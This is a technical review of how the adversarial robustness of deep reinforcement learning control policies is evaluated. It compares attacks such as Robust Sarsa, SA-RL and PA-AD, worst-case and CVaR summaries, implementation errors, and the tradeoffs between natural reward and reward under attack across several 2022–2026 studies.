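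The similarities were low, so the best attacker settings against one defense were mostly not the best against another. Evaluators often choose a few settings that work well on existing policies and use them to test a new defense. If all of those settings fail, the new policy looks robust even though the attackers were just badly tuned for it. Using the same attackers to compare defenses can therefore favor the defense they are tuned worst for.

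The test used only one attacker per setting, so part of the mismatch may come from luck in training. Repeating the search against the same policy with new seeds would show how much, but the published results compare only different defenses. If luck were the main cause, an evaluator could train a few settings many times instead of trying hundreds. The overlap also doesn't measure how much a shared set of settings would overstate the reward, since a setting just outside the top 5% may do almost as much damage.

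Random search is an alternative to a full grid that needs less compute. It draws settings at random from the same ranges. Andam and colleagues compared the two by attacking PA-ATLA policies with Robust Sarsa. They ran random searches with 7, 14, 28 and 56 settings, and none found a stronger attack than the grid of 144, though the larger searches came closer.

They prefer the grid, partly because other researchers can repeat it exactly. But the comparison does not show that a grid finds stronger attacks for the same effort. If both methods were equally good, a search with 144 settings would find the stronger attack about 72% of the time against one with 56, because it has more attempts. Random search is therefore still a reasonable choice for someone who can train only 50 attackers, as long as they treat the result as a looser estimate.

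### Why the average attacker is a poor guide

An evaluator with hundreds of results for each policy has to decide how to summarize them. Suppose two policies each face 100 attackers. Policy A earns a reward of 5,000 against 95 of them and only 200 against the other 5. Policy B earns 4,000 against 90 and 3,500 against the other 10.

| Summary over attackers | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,760 | 3,950 |
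| Median | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Mean of the worst 20% | 3,800 | 3,750 |
| Mean of the worst 10% | 2,600 | 3,500 |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 200 | 3,500 |
| Minimum | 200 | 3,500 |

Policy A ranks higher by both mean and median, but it loses almost everything to an attacker who finds one of the five damaging settings. Andam and colleagues found the same pattern in real results from five policies, each tested against 432 PA-AD attackers. The policy that ranked first by both mean and median failed badly against some attackers, while a lower-ranked policy never did.

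The worst-case value is a minimum over attackers, so the lowest reward is its natural estimate. The rows between the median and the minimum are values of conditional value at risk ($\text{CVaR}_\alpha$), the average reward over the most damaging fraction $\alpha$ of attackers. For example, $\text{CVaR}_{0.05}$ is the average over the worst 5%. A small $\alpha$ suits someone who can't tolerate even a rare failure, and a larger one suits someone who expects a mixture of strong and weak attacks.

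The choice of $\alpha$ can change a ranking, as it does between the worst 10% and the worst 20% in the table. On Walker2d, Andam and colleagues found that Advis did better than SA regularization when they averaged over the worst 2% of attackers or fewer, but worse when they included more.

CVaR also depends on which attackers the evaluator includes. Adding 100 harmless attackers against policy A would raise its $\text{CVaR}_{0.05}$ from 200 to 2,600 without making the policy safer. The minimum would stay at 200. Apart from sampling noise, adding attackers can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged.

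The published minimums can also mislead because Andam and colleagues report each attacker's interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of the test runs and averages the rest. Suppose an attack makes a hopper fall in 200 of 1,000 runs, leaving rewards of 300 in those runs and 3,000 in the others. The ordinary mean is 2,460, but the interquartile mean is 3,000, as if the attack had done nothing. If the hopper falls in all but a few runs, the interquartile mean can instead be too low. The worst-case value is an expected return, so the ordinary mean of each attacker's runs would match it better.

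Selection adds another bias. For each method, the researchers reported the policy that held up best under the full search. This favors policies whose attackers happened to fail, so the true worst-case value is probably somewhat lower than the reported minimum.

### Optimal in theory, beaten in practice

Unlike Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD are optimal in theory. But in the main results of the Advis paper, which cover six training methods on three tasks, Robust Sarsa produced the lowest reward in 10 of 18 cases, SA-RL in 7 and PA-AD in 1. PA-AD used 68% of the CPU time and Robust Sarsa used 12%.

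In the companion paper by Andam and colleagues, Robust Sarsa won 13 of 24 cases, SA-RL 8 and PA-AD 3. Nine cases appear in both papers. Counting each case once, the two papers together give 17 wins for Robust Sarsa, 12 for SA-RL and 4 for PA-AD.

These counts exaggerate some differences. In 7 of the 18 Advis cases, the strongest attack beat the next by fewer than 50 points, and PA-AD's only win was by 8. A better measure of an attack is how far the estimate would rise without it. By that measure, an evaluator who left out Robust Sarsa, SA-RL or PA-AD would have missed a serious weakness in at least one case. Without Robust Sarsa, one Walker2d estimate would have been more than 2,100 points higher, in the PA-ATLA case described earlier. Without SA-RL, another would have been more than 1,000 points higher. PA-AD made almost no difference in the Advis paper, but it lowered one Walker2d estimate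 by more than 1,000 points in the companion paper.

The proofs hold only for exact solutions, so an approximate solution to the full problem can be a weaker attack than a good solution to a simpler one. Robust Sarsa solves a simpler problem because it ignores later attacks and can learn from undisturbed runs. SA-RL and PA-AD must find a damaging sequence of attacks by trial and error, which may be especially hard when the victim has learned to resist attacks, because early attempts barely change the reward. This would fit the earlier results on ordinary PPO policies, where SA-RL beat Robust Sarsa in all four tasks.

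This doesn't fully explain PA-AD's decline. In 2022, *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* reported that PA-AD was the most damaging attack against 11 of 12 policies trained for robustness, and Robust Sarsa against none. The wider search for Robust Sarsa settings may explain part of the reversal, but the two studies also used different policies and code.

The Advis paper's 2026 description of PA-AD is also inconsistent. In the main text, the optimizer brings the victim's action as close as possible to the director's target, but in the appendix formula there is no target, and the optimizer only moves the action as far as possible from its original value. The formula is probably a misprint, but if the code followed it, the director had no influence on the attack, and PA-AD's poor results are little evidence of how well the method works.

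### Errors that spread with the code

Code can distort a comparison as much as a bad choice of attackers. Andam and colleagues found an error in the original program for SA regularization, which researchers had reused in later programs, including those for ATLA and WocaR-RL. The error affects the search for the most disruptive false observation, which relies on random noise to leave its starting point:

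$$x_{k+1} = \text{proj}\left(x_k + \eta \nabla \mathcal{R}(x_k) + \sqrt{\frac{2\eta}{\beta}}\,\zeta\right).$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ measures the change in the actions, $\eta$ is the step size, $\zeta$ is random noise, $\beta$ controls its strength, and "proj" returns the result to the perturbation set. The faulty program multiplied the noise by an extra $\eta$. With a budget of 0.075 and ten steps, $\eta$ is 0.0075, so the noise was about 130 times too small. It was even smaller early in training, when the budget is only starting to grow. As a result, the search barely left the true observation and found almost no change in the actions, so the penalty had little effect.

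The error weakens policies trained with this search, so their published scores may understate what the method can do. It doesn't affect the version of SA regularization that uses convex relaxation. Andam and colleagues also found that another search method, power iteration, estimated the largest change better with one step than the noisy search did with ten.

Other programs differed from the papers that described them. The WocaR-RL code, for example, left out the extra weight on states where a mistake would be catastrophic. Andam and colleagues therefore wrote new versions of six training methods and six kinds of attack, and released them as a library called advrl. It saves the settings, random seeds and reward of every test run, so others can recompute a minimum or a CVaR without repeating the search. But the 2026 results come from these new versions, so the original policies might have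 done better or worse.

*RoAd-RL*, a library and benchmark from June 2026, tests six agents, trained with DQN, PPO or SAC on a lunar landing task and a highway driving task, in 192 combinations of agent, attack and defense. The defenses filter the observations before the policy receives them, and some did more harm than the attacks. In the landing task, a DQN agent under FGSM kept an average of 79% of its normal score over a range of attack budgets without a defense. With a filter that replaced suspicious observations, its score became strongly negative.

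The benchmark's attacks are FGSM, its iterative version, and a method that changes only the most influential numbers in an observation. None of them is trained to plan ahead, so the results are loose upper estimates of the worst-case value. The library also computes CVaR, but over the worst test runs rather than the worst attackers, so these figures are not comparable with those above.

Its main score, the area under the curve of reward against budget, can hide a collapse in reward. The tests use budgets from 0 to 0.05, with none between 0.025 and 0.05. An agent that kept its full reward up to 0.025 and lost all of it at 0.05 would score 0.75, the same as one that lost a quarter of its reward at every budget.

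## What natural reward misses in measured policies

A score of 21 in Pong is perfect, so natural reward cannot separate two policies that both reach it. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2024) tested seven DQN policies on Pong, and six of them scored 21.0 without an attack. Under the MAD attack, the ordinary policy scored −20.0, a WocaR-RL policy scored 18.7, and the best of the six scored 20.8. The paper gives the attack's budget as 0.15, which would be nearly 13 times the usual 3/255 if pixels are scaled from 0 to 1. MAD does not plan ahead, so the worst-case scores of the two high-scoring policies may be much lower.

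RoadRunner has no perfect score, but two policies tested on it in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* earned almost the same natural reward. An ordinary DQN scored 46,278, and SA-DQN, a DQN trained with the SA penalty, scored 46,440. The PA-AD attack reduced the ordinary DQN's score to 0 with a budget of 0.0005. SA-DQN still scored 38,652 at 1/255, a budget about eight times as large. The comparison somewhat favored SA-DQN, because it played a version of the game with six actions instead of 18, which left the attacker fewer mistakes to cause.

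### Walker2d and Ant in 2022

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* also attacked robots whose natural rewards were similar. ATLA here refers to the strongest 2021 version, which has a memory and the SA penalty.

| Task | Policy | Natural | Under SA-RL | Under PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | PPO | 4,472 | 1,086 | 804 |
| Walker2d | SA-PPO | 4,487 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| Ant | PPO | 5,687 | −872 | −2,580 |
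| Ant | ATLA | 5,359 | 3,765 | 220 |
| Ant | PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

The two Walker2d policies are 15 points apart without an attack. Under SA-RL, SA-PPO leads by 1,822 points and looks far more robust. Under PA-AD, the stronger attack, its lead is only 238 points, so most of the apparent difference disappears. The remaining lead is too large to be sampling noise, but another attack might eliminate it too.

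On Ant, the ATLA and PA-ATLA policies earned nearly the same reward both without an attack and under SA-RL. Under PA-AD, the ATLA policy lost almost all of its reward, while the PA-ATLA policy kept more than half of its natural reward. Testing only with SA-RL would have made the two look equally robust. Part of the difference may be due to training, since ATLA trains against SA-RL attackers and PA-ATLA against PA-AD attackers. On Hopper, the PA-ATLA policy earned less than the ATLA policy under SA-RL (1,529 against 1,772).

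### The 2026 re-evaluation

The large attacker search that Andam and colleagues ran in September 2026 covers eleven training methods across their two papers. One of these, RADIAL, by Oikarinen and colleagues, trains the policy on the same pessimistic action probabilities as Advis, but one step at a time. In the table, "+ SA" means the training also included the SA penalty, and "Lowest" is the reward under the most damaging attacker.

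| Method | Walker2d natural | Walker2d lowest | HalfCheetah natural | HalfCheetah lowest | Hopper natural | Hopper lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR-RL | 6,403 | 185 | 5,666 | −89 | 3,317 | 596 |
| ATLA | 6,132 | 222 | 5,401 | 343 | 3,261 | 869 |
| SA-PPO | 6,129 | 401 | 4,903 | 3,796 | 3,555 | 1,129 |
| PA-ATLA | 5,781 | 1,624 | 4,294 | 1,934 | 3,106 | 615 |
| RaC-SA | 5,763 | 3,866 | 4,983 | 4,802 | 2,276 | 1,074 |
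| RaC-Radial | 5,585 | 4,644 | 5,903 | 3,728 | 2,617 | 1,487 |
| WocaR-RL + SA | 4,800 | 4,444 | 4,786 | 4,397 | 3,147 | 1,151 |
| Advis | 4,627 | 2,155 | 4,781 | 4,111 | 2,600 | 1,569 |
| RADIAL + SA | 4,588 | 3,977 | 5,272 | 4,614 | 2,877 | 1,054 |
| RaC-Mono | 4,434 | 1,603 | 5,335 | 4,670 | 2,782 | 1,157 |
| RADIAL | 3,114 | 543 | 4,054 | 4,028 | 3,487 | 859 |

On Walker2d, the rewards of PA-ATLA and RaC-SA differ by 18 points without an attack, but their lowest rewards under attack differ by 2,242. On HalfCheetah, the gap between ATLA and RaC-Mono grows from 66 points to more than 4,300. The methods differ much less on Hopper, where every policy lost more than a third of its reward under attack and the best kept only 1,569.

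WocaR-RL has the highest natural reward on Walker2d and the lowest reward under attack. Andam and colleagues removed the SA penalty that Liang and colleagues had included, in order to test the rest of the method separately, so this result does not refute the original design. In 2022, Liang and colleagues reported that their version earned 20% more reward than PA-ATLA on Walker2d under the strongest attack. In the 2026 results, WocaR-RL kept nearly three times as much reward as PA-ATLA when it included the penalty and about a ninth as much when it did not. The worst-attack critic evidently contributes little on this task unless something also keeps the policy's actions steady.

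### Worst-case return as a constraint

SA-PPO and RADIAL add a robustness penalty to the training objective, and someone has to choose the penalty's weight in advance. RaC, short for "robustness as a constraint", adjusts the weight during training. Andam and colleagues have the policy maximize its natural return, subject to a limit on how much of it an attacker could take away. In RaC-SA and RaC-Radial, the limit is a fraction $\eta$ of the current natural return:

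$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{wc}) \le \eta\,|J(\pi_k)|.$$

Here $J(\pi^{wc})$ is the return under the optimal attacker and $\pi_k$ is the policy before the update. If the natural return is 300 and $\eta$ is 0.2, the constraint allows an attacker to reduce the return by at most 60. After each batch of runs, the program raises the weight if the estimated reduction is above 60 and lowers it if the reduction is below 60. The true reduction is unknown during training, so RaC-SA and RaC-Radial use upper bounds on it, built from the SA and RADIAL penalties. RaC-Mono instead requires that the worst-case return not fall from one update to the next.

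The tolerance $\eta$ is a poor predictor of the loss that attacks cause. The RaC-SA policy for Walker2d was trained with a tolerance of 10% and lost 33% of its score, while the one for HalfCheetah was trained with a tolerance of 50% and lost 4%. Some mismatch is unavoidable, because the constraint applies to an estimate of discounted return and the program leaves out part of the bound. But with gaps this large, $\eta$ is better understood as a training setting than as a limit on the finished policy's loss.

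The tolerance also needs tuning. Under the Robust Sarsa attack on HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial's reward was 4,680 with a tolerance of 20% but only 888 with a stricter 10%.

### What the large spreads allow one to conclude

Scores vary widely between runs. On Walker2d, under the most damaging attackers, the standard deviation is 1,286 for PA-ATLA and 1,335 for RaC-SA, so some of the RaC-SA policy's runs probably scored below some of the PA-ATLA policy's. But with 1,000 runs per attacker, each average has a standard error of only about 40 points, so chance cannot plausibly explain the difference of 2,242 between the averages.

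But each row in the table describes a single policy, the best one found in a search over training settings. The comparison supports the claim that this RaC-SA policy withstood the attackers better than this PA-ATLA policy. It does not show how often retraining with RaC-SA would produce such a policy.

The published averages are interquartile means, which exclude the highest and lowest quarters of runs, but the standard deviations provide some evidence about those runs. The WocaR-RL policy averages 185 points on Walker2d with a standard deviation of 1,907, so a minority of its runs must have scored much higher. If every run scored either 185 or the full natural reward, about a tenth would have earned the full reward, and the ordinary mean would be about 840, still far below the natural reward.

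The same calculation could change the order of the leading policies. RaC-Radial has the highest minimum on Walker2d, 4,644, ahead of WocaR-RL with the SA penalty at 4,444. Under Robust Sarsa, however, RaC-Radial's interquartile mean is 4,849 with a standard deviation of 2,002. If its bad runs were early falls with almost no reward, they made up about 22% of its runs, and its ordinary mean was about 3,800. The same assumption gives a mean of about 4,280 for WocaR-RL with the SA penalty, whose standard deviation is 842. WocaR-RL with the SA penalty may well be ahead by the ordinary mean, which is closer to the worst-case value. The saved rewards of the individual runs would show whether it is.

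### Does robustness have to cost natural reward?

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary PPO with ARPO, which trains a policy to maximize reward under the strongest attacker, and proposes a compromise called BARPO. The table gives each policy's natural reward, followed by its lowest reward under six attacks.

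| Task | PPO | ARPO | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

ARPO raised the lowest reward in every task but reduced the natural reward by between 32% and 72%. In theory, robustness need not reduce natural reward, as long as false observations never change which action is best.

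Li and colleagues argue that robust training lowers natural reward because of how it searches for a policy, not because of its goal. Gradient training improves a policy in small steps and stops where no small step helps. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a slow walk earns 1,700 naturally and 1,600 under attack, a clumsy run earns 3,000 and −500, and a skilled run earns 5,000 and 2,800. Ordinary training can pass from the walk through the clumsy run to the skilled one, because natural reward rises all the way. Training against the strongest attacker stops at the walk, because the clumsy run earns far less under attack. In a small task with two states and two actions, Li and colleagues found that about a third of starting policies got stuck at a poor solution in this way.

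BARPO therefore trains against a weaker attacker, which works like MAD, and also keeps the ordinary training objective. Its policies earned more natural reward than PPO on Hopper and Walker2d and came within 7% of PPO on the other two tasks. Their lowest rewards were far above those of both PPO and ARPO.

In a simpler experiment in the same paper, Li and colleagues added the ordinary objective to ARPO on HalfCheetah. The natural reward rose from 1,412 to 4,997 while the lowest reward under attack stayed at about 1,080, so ARPO's lower natural reward had not made the policy more robust.

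Some of the paper's results do show a tradeoff between natural reward and the lowest reward under attack. On Walker2d, BARPO without the ordinary objective had a natural reward of about 4,270 and a lowest reward of about 3,470. Adding the objective raised the natural reward to 4,732 but reduced the lowest reward to 2,699. The 2026 search did not include BARPO, so BARPO's lowest rewards may also fall under equally thorough attacks.

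The 2026 results are also mixed. Adding the SA penalty to WocaR-RL on Walker2d lowered natural reward by 1,603 points and raised reward under attack by 4,259. Adding it to RADIAL raised natural reward from 3,114 to 4,588 and the lowest reward under attack from 543 to 3,977. On HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial had the highest natural reward of the eleven policies and still earned 3,728 under attack.

Walker2d shows the clearest tradeoff between natural reward and reward under attack. Among the six policies with the highest natural reward, those with less natural reward have a higher lowest reward under attack. Across these six, from WocaR-RL to RaC-Radial, natural reward falls by 13% and the lowest reward under attack rises by about 4,460 points. By the published averages, the other five policies do worse than RaC-Radial on both measures.

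In Hopper, Advis and RaC-Radial have the two highest minimums, but their natural rewards are more than 900 points below SA-PPO's. Neither 2026 paper lists an ordinary PPO policy, so the results cannot show how much natural reward the defenses lose compared with an undefended policy. I think a modest loss is likely in some tasks, and that the very large losses in the literature mostly reflect poor training.

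### Can the worst case be too pessimistic?

A policy that ignores its observations loses nothing when they are attacked, so it scores well on measures of loss however little it earns. Li and colleagues divide the loss under attack by the natural reward. By this measure ARPO is by far the most robust policy on Ant, with a loss of under 4% compared with 44% for BARPO. But BARPO's lowest reward is 2,825 points, while ARPO's is 1,648. The worst-case value correctly ranks BARPO higher because it measures the reward that remains under attack.

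The worst-case value has a different weakness. It does not measure how well a policy performs under anything milder. Under random noise on Walker2d, the PPO policy earned 4,628 and the ARPO policy 1,815. An operator whose sensors are only noisy would do much better with PPO, despite its lower worst case. Belaire and colleagues criticize methods that maximize the minimum reward for this weakness. In their test on a simulated highway merge, one such method, CARRL, scored 12.6 without an attack and 12.0 at its lowest. WocaR-RL scored 14.9 and 11.7, so CARRL did 0.3 points better under attack but 2.3 points worse in normal driving. Andam and colleagues agree that judging a policy only by its worst case can be too conservative when an occasional failure is tolerable.

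Belaire and colleagues' method, A3B, estimates which true states an attacker might be hiding behind the current observation. It penalizes actions that would earn less in those states than in the observed one, while still maximizing natural reward. On Walker2d, the A3B policy scored 5,341 without an attack and 4,931 under PA-AD, while PPO scored 5,002 and 427. But they trained each PA-AD attacker for only 500 episodes, at most a quarter of the 2 million steps in the 2026 search, and they report no tests on robots against SA-RL or Robust Sarsa. Andam and colleagues left A3B out of their comparison because it did not converge within 2 million training steps.

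Reporting both the reward without an attack and the lowest reward under attack answers much of the objection, because a reader can weigh the two. On Hopper, SA-PPO earns 955 points more than Advis without an attack, but its lowest reward is 441 points below that of Advis. If some runs face the most damaging attacker and the rest face none, Advis is the better choice only when attacks affect more than 68% of runs. On Walker2d, RaC-Radial becomes a better choice than WocaR-RL once attacks affect about 15% of runs. These thresholds are approximate because the lowest rewards are upper estimates of the worst case.

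A curve of reward against attack budget includes attackers of intermediate strength, which two numbers leave out. Andam and colleagues report these rewards on Hopper under the Robust Sarsa attack, with the natural reward in the first column.

| Method | ε = 0 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.075 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 3,555 | 1,366 | 1,363 | 1,079 |
| RADIAL | 3,487 | 1,004 | 859 | 820 |
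| Advis | 2,600 | 2,006 | 1,613 | 1,116 |

SA-PPO is ahead with correct observations, Advis is well ahead at an error size of 0.05, and by 0.10 the difference between them is small enough to be noise. The case for Advis therefore depends on expecting moderate errors. In RoadRunner, the ranking of two RADIAL policies reverses more sharply. The one trained with DQN scored 38,214 points at 1/255 and 1,366 at 3/255, while the one trained with an actor-critic method scored 30,550 and 29,768. If attacks stay at 1/255, the actor-critic policy scores more than 7,600 points lower.

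Another way to soften the worst case is to average over only the most damaging attackers. Including milder attacks can change which policy ranks higher. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* ranked policies by their average over five attacks, one of which was random noise. On Walker2d, this put SA-PPO slightly ahead of ATLA, at 3,259 against 3,178, because SA-PPO scored very well under the random noise. Over the two most damaging attacks on each policy, ATLA averaged 2,232 and SA-PPO 1,975.
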